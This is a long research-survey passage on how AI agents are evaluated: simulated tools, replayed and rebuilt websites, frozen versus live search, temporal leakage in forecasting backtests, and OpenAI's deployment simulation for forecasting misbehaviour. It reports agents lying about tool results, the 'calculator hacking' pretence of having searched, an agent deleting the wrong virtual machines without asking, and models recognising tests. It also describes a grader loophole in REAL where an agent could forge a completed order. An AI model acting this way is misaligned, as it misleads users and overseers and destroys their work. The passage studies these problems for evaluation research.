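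A simulator can also change which agent looks better. In the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 solved 48% of tasks when it worked straight through and 59% when it could back up and retry. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o solved 32% working straight through and 31% with retries. Guo and colleagues suggest that retrying stopped helping because simulated tools fail less often, and they acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not reproduce ordinary connection failures. Their explanation is plausible, but the models and the grader also changed between the two papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

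### Giving simulators a memory

Later simulators try to keep track of state. *Gecko* (2026) keeps a compact record of what earlier calls changed and gives it to the model that writes the next result. In one test, a language model judged whether runs had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failed runs in both cases. With simulated tools, the judge therefore missed more successes but did not mistake more failures for successes.

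*MCP-Persona* (2026) replaces the simulating model with code that imitates each tool. To compare the code with the real tool, it first reconstructs the state that the real tool had before each recorded call. Without this step, a simulator with correct logic could fail the test only because it lacked a user who existed in the real system. A baseline simulator in the same comparison returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific error codes, which an agent often needs to decide whether to correct its arguments, wait or give up.

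*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator itself. It has 400 test cases from 167 environments, and a program supplies the correct result for each. It groups the cases by outcome and by how complicated a change the call makes. An overall average could hide the fact that a simulator handles lookups well but gets orders and cancellations wrong.

### How faithful is a recorded web page?

A recorded website can behave differently even if the agent never leaves the recorded path. A web page is partly a program, and replaying its files runs that program again under new conditions. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Web Execution Bundles*, measured the effect on about 8,000 popular websites. They saved each visit in two standard archive formats, HAR and WARC, and in their own new format, .web. They counted how often each page called certain JavaScript functions, which control the page's appearance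 and pass messages between its parts.

| | HAR replay | WARC replay | .web log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the original visit | 13.9% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Function counts that matched exactly | 54% | 54% | 93% |

In about nine in ten of the mismatches in the two replays, a function ran less often than in the original visit. For example, some pages exchange data with a bot-protection service, which cannot respond in a replay. One advertisement that had loaded on the live page appeared in replay only as a static logo. Scripts that depend on the clock or on random numbers can also run differently.

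Researchers read .web, a detailed log of what the browser did during the original visit, instead of running the page again. An agent cannot click on a log, so the 0.7% does not mean that .web provides a better replay for agents. For interactive tests, the relevant comparison is between replay and the live page, where the difference was 13–14%.

How much this matters depends on the task. A missing advertisement probably won't stop an agent from buying a lamp, but a missing date picker might. Hantke and colleagues measured page visits rather than long sequences of clicks and forms, so their figures don't show how often a recorded task breaks. Long sessions will probably have more trouble, because each page may need data that only the live server can produce.

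### Rebuilding the site

A working copy of a website avoids the coverage problem because it computes its responses instead of replaying them. WebArena established this approach for language-model agents in 2023 with self-hosted shopping, forum, content-management and software-development sites. An agent could reach its goal by any route the sites supported. But the sites took a lot of work to build, and *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, criticises WebArena for artificial tasks and for shortcuts that real sites do not offer.

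REAL has 112 tasks on 11 imitations of popular sites such as Amazon, Gmail and Uber. The data and the clock are fixed, so every agent starts from the same state. The sites leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, and they save each change, such as an item added to a basket, in the browser's storage. For tasks that require an action, the grader compares this storage before and after the run, whatever steps the agent took.

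Developers can also make REAL's sites slow or have them return particular errors. A recording can reproduce an error only if it happened during the original session. However, REAL's design may have a loophole, because agents are allowed to run their own code in the page, and code in the page can change the stored state. In principle, an agent could write a finished order into storage without using the shop.

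TRACE makes adding a new site much quicker. One expert completes the task once, and the toolkit saves the pages, network traffic and actions. Its six demonstrations, on sites including GitHub, Amazon and Airbnb, took less than 40 minutes to collect. They can include signing in and paying, since the replay never contacts the real service. But each recording covers one session. REAL's copies respond to many more routes, though they reproduce only the behaviour that their builders programmed. *TRACE* also presents its evaluation code as an example and does not report how other agents perform.

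Some newer systems use a recording to build a working environment. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents. It infers the original files and software from a recorded run, repeats the recorded calls and compares the results with the originals. If a missing package causes a difference, it installs the package and tries again. This check is useful, but it cannot confirm the contents of a file that the original agent never opened.

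WebAnything, released in October 2026, applies a similar idea to websites. One AI agent explores the real site and builds a copy, and another checks the copy in a separate session. The 244 copies come with 12,984 tasks. For the 84 sites with cost records, the average cost was $2.63 per site, excluding some model calls and all other computing.

Xie and colleagues compared five of the copies with WebHarbor's, which people built with the help of coding agents. They measured appearance on 14 saved pages and tested functions such as search, forms and saving changes.

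| | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity to the original (SSIM, maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Overlap with the original text (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Functions covered | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In a blind comparison, human judges preferred WebAnything's page in 12 of the 14 cases and called the other two ties, but WebHarbor passed more of the interaction tests. A copy that looks more like the original can still support fewer interactions, so screenshots alone are weak evidence that an agent can complete a task. The text measure probably exaggerates the difference, because Xie and colleagues extracted text from the originals with JavaScript off and from the copies with it on.

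The evidence for the rest of the collection is thinner. All 244 homepages returned a successful response, but two were blank, and 131 sites received no further review. In 219 construction reports, the building agent said that its copy had passed, but the checking agent failed 139 of those copies. Only 39 of the failures came with concrete evidence of a defect, and in nearly all of those the two agents may not have checked the same version under the same conditions. The true defect rate is therefore uncertain, but a builder's approval of its own copy is not enough to show that the copy works.

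Copies also go out of date. Xie and colleagues tried to compare copies with 12 live pages on five sites, but only three comparisons worked. Eight of the live pages were blocked or required a login. On the two pages from Coursera, an online course provider, the text overlap was 0.42. On the third, a weather page, it was 0.20, partly because the live site showed Hong Kong and the copy showed New York. Three pages are too few to estimate how quickly copies become outdated.

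### Do results carry over to live sites?

Kar and colleagues tested more directly whether such environments are useful. In addition to their recordings, they had a coding agent build about 2,800 small websites, because tasks that change stored data are hard to capture in a cache. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on both the recorded and the synthetic sites, then tested it on new synthetic sites and on the live web.

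| | New synthetic sites | Live web, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 24.8% |
| After training | 70.6% | 35.6% |

The score on synthetic sites was about twice the score on live ones, both before and after training. The tasks were different, so the gap does not reflect realism alone, but the 70.6% score on synthetic sites is not a forecast of live performance. The improvement from training did carry over to the live web, where the score rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 13.7 on the synthetic sites.

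On most of the benchmarks, training with the synthetic sites also worked better than training on recordings alone. This may be partly because a model learning by trial and error needs to see what happens when it tries something other than the recorded action. *MintAct* (2026) describes a later agent that uses both kinds of environment, and its 10,000 reinforcement-learning tasks come from the synthetic sites.

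## How much do frozen web pages change scores?

Many agents only search and read. Looking up a school's headmaster, for example, changes nothing on the school's website, so a saved page can serve the agent as well as a live one. Freezing pages is therefore simpler for these tasks than for interactive ones, where the recorded site must respond to what the agent does. Even so, four models in one direct comparison scored 7 to 38 points higher on saved pages than on the live web. Much of that difference probably comes from which pages were saved, and the comparison cannot show how much comes from freezing them.

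### Why scores on the live web drift

Answers go out of date as web pages change. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EverydayBench* with 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. Their grading model checks an agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cited. When they regraded the same answers, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, as prices, review counts and availability changed.

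The tasks themselves did not get harder. Huang and colleagues had three agents repeat all 77 tasks a month later and graded the new answers immediately. Scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents ranked in the same order. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability over a year, though in a much narrower field. It compared October 2024 and October 2025 copies of a collection of software documents. All but one of the 2024 questions still had full support in the 2025 copy, often in a competing project's files. The ranking of search models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, reached 0.978.

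Individual tasks can still fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces several such failures. In one task, the agent had to name the richest billionaire from the country that produces the most expensive tea, according to Forbes in April 2025. The country is China and the expected answer is Zhang Yiming. Live search returned a Wikipedia snippet based on an older ranking, so the agent answered Zhong Shanshan. In a version of the test without snippets, Forbes blocked the agent's requests. When the agent reached its limit of 20 steps, it answered Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate it had found in an article it could open.

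Blocking also caused the agent to fail a question about the current headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines attended. The school's live website repeatedly rejected the agent's requests, while the saved copy included a page about the headmaster and another announcing his successor. With both pages, the agent answered correctly. *TimeWarp* predicts that websites will become more restrictive towards automated visitors, so failures like this may become more common.

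The answer key for the headmaster question will also go out of date. Once the successor takes office, a live agent that correctly names him will be marked wrong. Freezing the pages together with the key prevents this. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images, instead writes a date into any question whose answer may change. The date keeps the answer constant, but search results still vary with the time, place and search provider.

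Live search can lead an agent to the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem. In the mildest, a search result's address contains the benchmark's name or a question number. In the second, the agent finds the passage the question is based on. In the worst, a page contains both the question and the answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

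Published records of earlier test runs can add to this material. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) released 26 engineering tasks and the full record of their agents' attempts, which a later agent with live search might find. Their own agents searched a web snapshot from 1 October 2026, before the tasks came out. Some looked for solutions to the benchmark and found none.

### Live and frozen scores in UniACE

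UniACE runs existing benchmarks through one shared harness. Zhu and colleagues used it to compare live and saved web pages on BFCL Web Search, which asks questions that take several linked searches, and on the research tasks of MultiAgentBench, which tests cooperating agents. In the table, "original" is the score from the benchmark's own software, "online" is the UniACE score with the live web, and "offline" is the UniACE score with saved pages.

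| Benchmark | Model | Original | Online | Offline | Gain from online to offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% | 34.5 points |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 7.5 points |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 7.0 points |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% | 37.7 points |

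These are old models, from 2024 and 2025, which Zhu and colleagues took from the benchmarks' original evaluations. They also ran four newer models, apparently on saved pages, but report no live scores for them. The newer models scored 68–87% on BFCL Web Search and 81–90% on MultiAgentBench Research. A stronger model might gain less from freezing because it can work around a blocked page, but we can't confirm that from this comparison.

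The better model in each pair stays ahead in every setting, but the size of its lead changes a great deal.

| Lead | Original | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash over Qwen3-30B-A3B (BFCL) | 36.5 points | 46.5 points | 19.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini over Llama-3.1-70B (MultiAgentBench) | 3.3 points | 4.3 points | 35.0 points |

Freezing web pages cut GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-70B by more than half on BFCL but multiplied it by eight on MultiAgentBench, so no fixed correction could turn offline scores into online ones. On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini looks about twice as good at research as Llama-3.1-70B offline, but the two look nearly equal online.

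On BFCL, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank partly because Gemini had less room to improve, but freezing the pages also removed a larger share of Qwen's failures (46%, compared with 26% of Gemini's). On MultiAgentBench, the model that was slightly ahead gained far more, so saved pages don't always help the weaker model most.

On MultiAgentBench, switching harnesses changed scores even more than freezing pages did. Both models scored about 54 points lower in UniACE with the live web than in the original harness. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to harness choices such as the prompts, the format of tool calls and how the agents coordinate. The original scores also come from earlier published runs, and the web, and possibly the grading model, had changed since then. Measuring the effect of freezing therefore requires comparing live and saved pages within the same harness, as the online and offline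 columns do.

### What else changed when the pages were frozen

Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the difference between online and offline scores as the causal effect of a changing web, because of how they made the snapshots. They crawled the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked the results by hand. For BFCL, they added pages from a second search for the same question and some irrelevant snippets, and had a language model summarise the text. The offline agent therefore reads short summaries from a small collection that includes the pages the answer key is based on, while the live agent has to find those pages among everything else on the web.

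This leaves the agent much less to read. Qwen took an average of 4.3 steps on BFCL both online and offline, but its input fell from 126,900 tokens (words or parts of words) to 16,900. In the tea question, a live Wikipedia page was about 13,000 characters long and began with menus and donation links. A saved Forbes record used for the same question had 176 characters. It contained the news that Zhang Yiming had moved up to second place on "a wealth ranking", which it didn't name. The agent concluded that he was the richest person in China. That was the expected answer, but it hardly follows from the record.

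On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini's score more than doubled offline, although it read about as much as it did online (184,000 tokens against 181,000). Llama read nearly two thirds less offline, but its score rose by only seven points. Less clutter therefore does not explain these results, and GPT-4o-mini's gain more likely came from better evidence in the saved pages.

Curated pages can also hide a flaw in a question. One BFCL task asks for the spouse of the mayor of the hometown of the fighter with the most wins in UFC title bouts. The fighter is Jon Jones, and the answer key treats Rochester, New York, as his hometown. Live search results featured Endicott, where he went to high school, more prominently, so the agent looked for the spouse of Endicott's mayor and found no answer. "Hometown" is ambiguous, though Zhu and colleagues classify the failure as a mismatch in the search results. Pages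 collected to support Rochester as the hometown make it easier for an agent to reach the expected answer.

A third condition would separate the effects of freezing and curation. Researchers could save everything the live search returned, including the clutter and the blocked pages, and rerun the same models on that copy. Any difference between this score and the live score would come from freezing and ordinary variation between runs, and any difference between this score and the offline score would come from curation.

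### Separating search from reasoning

*BrowseComp-Plus* freezes a collection of documents so that researchers can change the search tool without changing the documents. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it for web pages that support every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for more where it wasn't enough.

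To make the search harder, Chen and colleagues split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the Google results for these as distractors. The final collection has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with about six evidence documents per question. They tested models with two search methods, BM25 for matching keywords and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for matching meaning. They also gave two of the models all the evidence directly.

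| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.1 could answer nearly every question once it had the right documents, so most of its failures came from searching. Most of its lead over Qwen3-32B also came from searching, since the lead shrank from 25 points when both models used semantic search to 10 points when both were given the evidence. A test on the live web couldn't separate searching from answering, because nobody would know which documents the agent should have found.

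The search tool can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.5 points above Claude Opus 4 with keyword search and 7.5 points below it with search by meaning. Chance might explain the first difference, but not the second. Freezing the documents is therefore not enough to keep the test conditions the same, and reports of BrowseComp-Plus scores should name the search tool.

The benchmark leaves out 436 of the original questions, about a third. o3 supplied no usable evidence for 124 of them. Another 137 depended on at least one page that the researchers couldn't download, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. The remaining 175 failed the human check. This selection favours questions whose evidence is easy to find and download, while agents on the live web also have to deal with the rest.

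Agents in the standard set-up see only the first 512 tokens of each of five search results. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appears only after the first 512 tokens of the documents that contain it. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A collection of 100,000 documents is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million documents. That is about 98 times the original size, though they describe it as roughly ten times. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with search by meaning but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. The only other model in this test, Search-R1, was about as weak, so we can infer little from these results about how a stronger agent would cope.

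Researchers have since moved the questions to a far larger collection. *CORE* (November 2026), a paper on search agents, uses all 830 questions and also a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents from ClimbMix, a web collection that other researchers built independently of it. This answers the objection that the documents were collected to fit the questions. But the larger version keeps only questions for which ClimbMix supports every step, so the answer is still guaranteed to be in the collection.

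Freezing web pages matters much less when agents hardly need the web. Cole and colleagues ran five models on their engineering tasks both without web access and with search over their snapshot, and found no measurable difference in the average score. Few agents searched unless instructed to. A review of runs that used the web found 180 retrieved ideas in the finished work, 132 of which also appeared in the same model's runs without web access.

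### When later information leaks into the past

Some tests need the web as it was on a particular date. For example, a researcher can test how well a model forecasts, without waiting for future events, by asking it a question from 2021 whose outcome is already known. The model may search only for material from before the question's date. Such a backtest is valid only if the search returns nothing that people learned later.

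Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and collected around 100 pages per question. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

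| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff but listed launches up to 2023.
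- **Surrounding content.** A 2016 article was itself harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which suggests the answer to a question about whether war would break out by 2024.

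Leaks were more common for older questions, whose pages had more time to change. About 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score. If pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over N questions is

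(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

gpt-oss-120b answered 93 forecasting questions from 2025, after its training data ended, with different sets of documents. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

| Documents supplied | Average number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No information from after the cutoff | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major leaks, including revealed answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
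| Revealed answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean documents hardly helped, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaks. But the experiment exaggerates the problem for a typical backtest, because it includes only questions whose answers Google had revealed and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally accompany them. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. If only the 41% of questions with a revealed answer benefited, and each improved as much as in this experiment, the average score would fall by about 0.055.

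Cole and colleagues found an effect of about that size when they checked their snapshot service. They had a model make forecasts, as of a past date, for 150 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With only a filter on publication dates, the model beat the market's forecasts by 0.052 in Brier score. With snapshots from that date, it did no better than the market. This is good evidence that the snapshots removed most of the leakage, although a model that forecasts worse than the market could also have matched it with a little help from leaks.

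Stricter filtering can make leaks rare without removing them. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting forecasts, audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the chance lower for most questions.

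Even if a page has not changed since the cutoff, its search rank can reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google still uses its current ranking system when a user limits results to 2022. A page about a company that was obscure then may appear first because the company later became famous. Saving the text of old pages doesn't prevent this if a modern search engine ranks them. Cole and colleagues tested for this effect and found that their snapshot slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did.

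The model's memory is another source of leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that a model may recall an outcome from its training data. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably, because models often misidentify when a fact became known. A snapshot can't prevent this kind of leak, so a backtest also needs questions from after the model's training data ends.

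The date of a search also affects tasks other than forecasting. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in the abstracts of famous scientific papers, with Google results limited to three years before publication, the year of publication or three years after. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, all of which are now very old. Performance varied with the search date, but less for the more capable models. They show this only in charts and don't give numbers for the size of the effect.

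In a second experiment, the agent had to choose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default it picked the most recent year, regardless of the paper's age. Xian and colleagues then told it to reason step by step about which dates were relevant. For papers published in 2015 with half the words missing, this instruction raised the similarity between GPT-4-turbo's output and the real abstract from 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is the same meaning, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 0.79 to 0.61.

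Both experiments probably understate how much the date matters. The models may have memorised well-known abstracts in training, which would make them less dependent on search. Google's date filter also lets some later pages through, so some searches meant to stop three years before publication may have returned pages about the finished paper.

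## Can replayed conversations predict how a model will behave after release?

In deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, developers take real conversations between users and an older model, delete the model's last response and have a new model replace it. They use the share of new responses that contain some kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on three releases of OpenAI's models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team made forecasts before seeing the outcome, the method did no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

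### How the forecast works

Ordinary safety tests are poor at predicting how often something will go wrong. Testers usually choose prompts because they are difficult, so a 10% failure rate in the test is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use. The prompts may also miss uses that nobody thought of, and models often detect that they are tests. A random sample of real conversations largely avoids these problems.

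Williams and colleagues pick a user's message at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to and including it. The new model then writes the next response, and a grading model labels it for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way. They write X → Y for model X answering in conversations that began with model Y. For example, the simulated rate r(5.4 → 5.2) is a forecast of r(5.4), the rate at which GPT-5.4 will misbehave in real use.

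The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 categories of behaviour cover harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others cover forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool returned.

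The new model writes only one response per conversation, so evaluators don't have to simulate the user's reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How good were the forecasts?

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

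These figures are less impressive than they look, because rates differ widely between categories and often change little between releases. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses but reasoned that it was being tested in only about 2. Any forecast that reflects such differences will correlate highly with the outcome. Calculated from the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation with the outcome is about 0.88 and its median error is a factor of about 1.5. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87 and about the same median error.

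The simulation is more useful when a rate changes a lot, although it also made some large mistakes. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
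| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

To compare the simulation with other forecasts, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed count unlikely. If the forecast rate is p and K of N responses show the behaviour, the score is

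−(1/N) [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The simulation beat GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (lower is better). Its success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. But a developer can't use this to choose the better method, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

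Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover only nine categories of harmful content, which leaves 13 changes of at least 1.5 times to compare. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%) and the prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

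Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. Even the GPT-5.4 forecasts are not quite pre-release predictions, because the team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. The corrections raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the prompts in forecasting rates from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team no longer describes that result as confirmatory.

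### Why the worst forecast was so wrong

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 700,000 conversations, that is about 246 cases instead of 12. The forecast also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new model's conversations, or because the replay software differs from the software that users get. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations:

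r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old openings, because the model and the replay software are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of the replay software, because it compares GPT-5.4 in replay with GPT-5.4 in real use. The two effects can offset each other. If old openings double a rate and the software halves it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

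With perfect replay software, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old openings therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, and the replay software accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the error came mainly from a difference between the systems that generated responses in the simulation and in ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, and they do not attribute the error to stale tool results. But OpenAI also lists changing web results and local files as a difficulty, and calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so differences in how that tool behaved could have contributed.

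OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later release, describes a partial remedy, which is to compare simulations of both models on the same kind of openings rather than compare a simulation of the new model with the old model's real rates. If the replay software halves a rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. This does not help if the software affects the two models differently.

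By then, the median error from the replay software was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI measured this by replaying GPT-5.5, the previous model, on its own conversations. But it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since, which makes those forecasts much less useful as evidence.

The GPT-5.6 simulation contained no calculator hacking. The earlier software produced only about a twentieth of the real cases for GPT-5.4, so finding none with it would be weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Finding none with the new software is more reassuring only if that software reproduces the behaviour in models known to have it.

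The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. But this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and it was found in retrospect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

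### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

To respond in a replayed chat, the new model often needs only the text of the conversation. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. Rebuilding everything those calls depend on is usually impractical, and using the live systems is usually unsafe.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 wrote the new final turns, and GPT-5.4 acted as the simulator, with four aids:

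- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. This also reproduces temporary failures, such as a service that was down, which matter because unexpected tool errors often lead models to misbehave. It helps less when the new agent takes a different path, as with any recording.
- **The code as it was.** The simulator has a container with the right version of the code, including files that the user had not yet saved to version control. It can run commands there and return real output, as long as they need nothing from outside.
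- **Past tool results.** A searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look things up in network services but can't change them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared opening of a session followed by two final turns, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

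A judge guessing at random would also produce 50%, but the 11.6% shows that this judge could recognise a poor simulation. A newer judge may be better at detecting simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI used Sol itself as the judge, and it mistook the simulated turn for the real one 42% of the time.

The more serious limitation is that a result can look real and still be false, as with StableToolBench's simulated tools. The judge sees two transcripts but not the servers and files behind them, so it can only assess whether a result is plausible. Williams and colleagues also adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to make its output harder to identify, which favors plausible results whether or not they are correct. The database of past results has the same weakness, since it shows what a tool's output looks like but not what the tool would have returned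 in this case. Even the network access can produce false results, because a service may have changed since the original session.

In an incident described in the GPT-5.6 system card, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which it knew only by name. It could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. If a simulator without access to that system had to answer the lookup, the most plausible result would be a list that includes the three machines the user named. The agent would then delete the right machines, the judge would see nothing odd, and the simulation would miss the misbehaviour.

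Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions with simulated tools, and its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. If false results had often changed what the agent did, the rates would probably have differed more. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model replaying its own session tends to repeat its original calls and can receive the original results. A new model will probably depart from the session more often. Total rates can also match even if the simulator hides some failures and causes others. Comparing simulated and real results call by call would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report one.

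OpenAI has since used the method for two more models. On internal coding sessions, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of a similar size. This is encouraging, although some of the openings came from earlier internal use of a nearly finished Sol rather than from the older model's sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

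### Does a replayed conversation look like a test?

A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make a forecast too optimistic. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways, using responses by GPT-5.2. First, they gave each full conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether the conversation came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model.

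| Sign | Real use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
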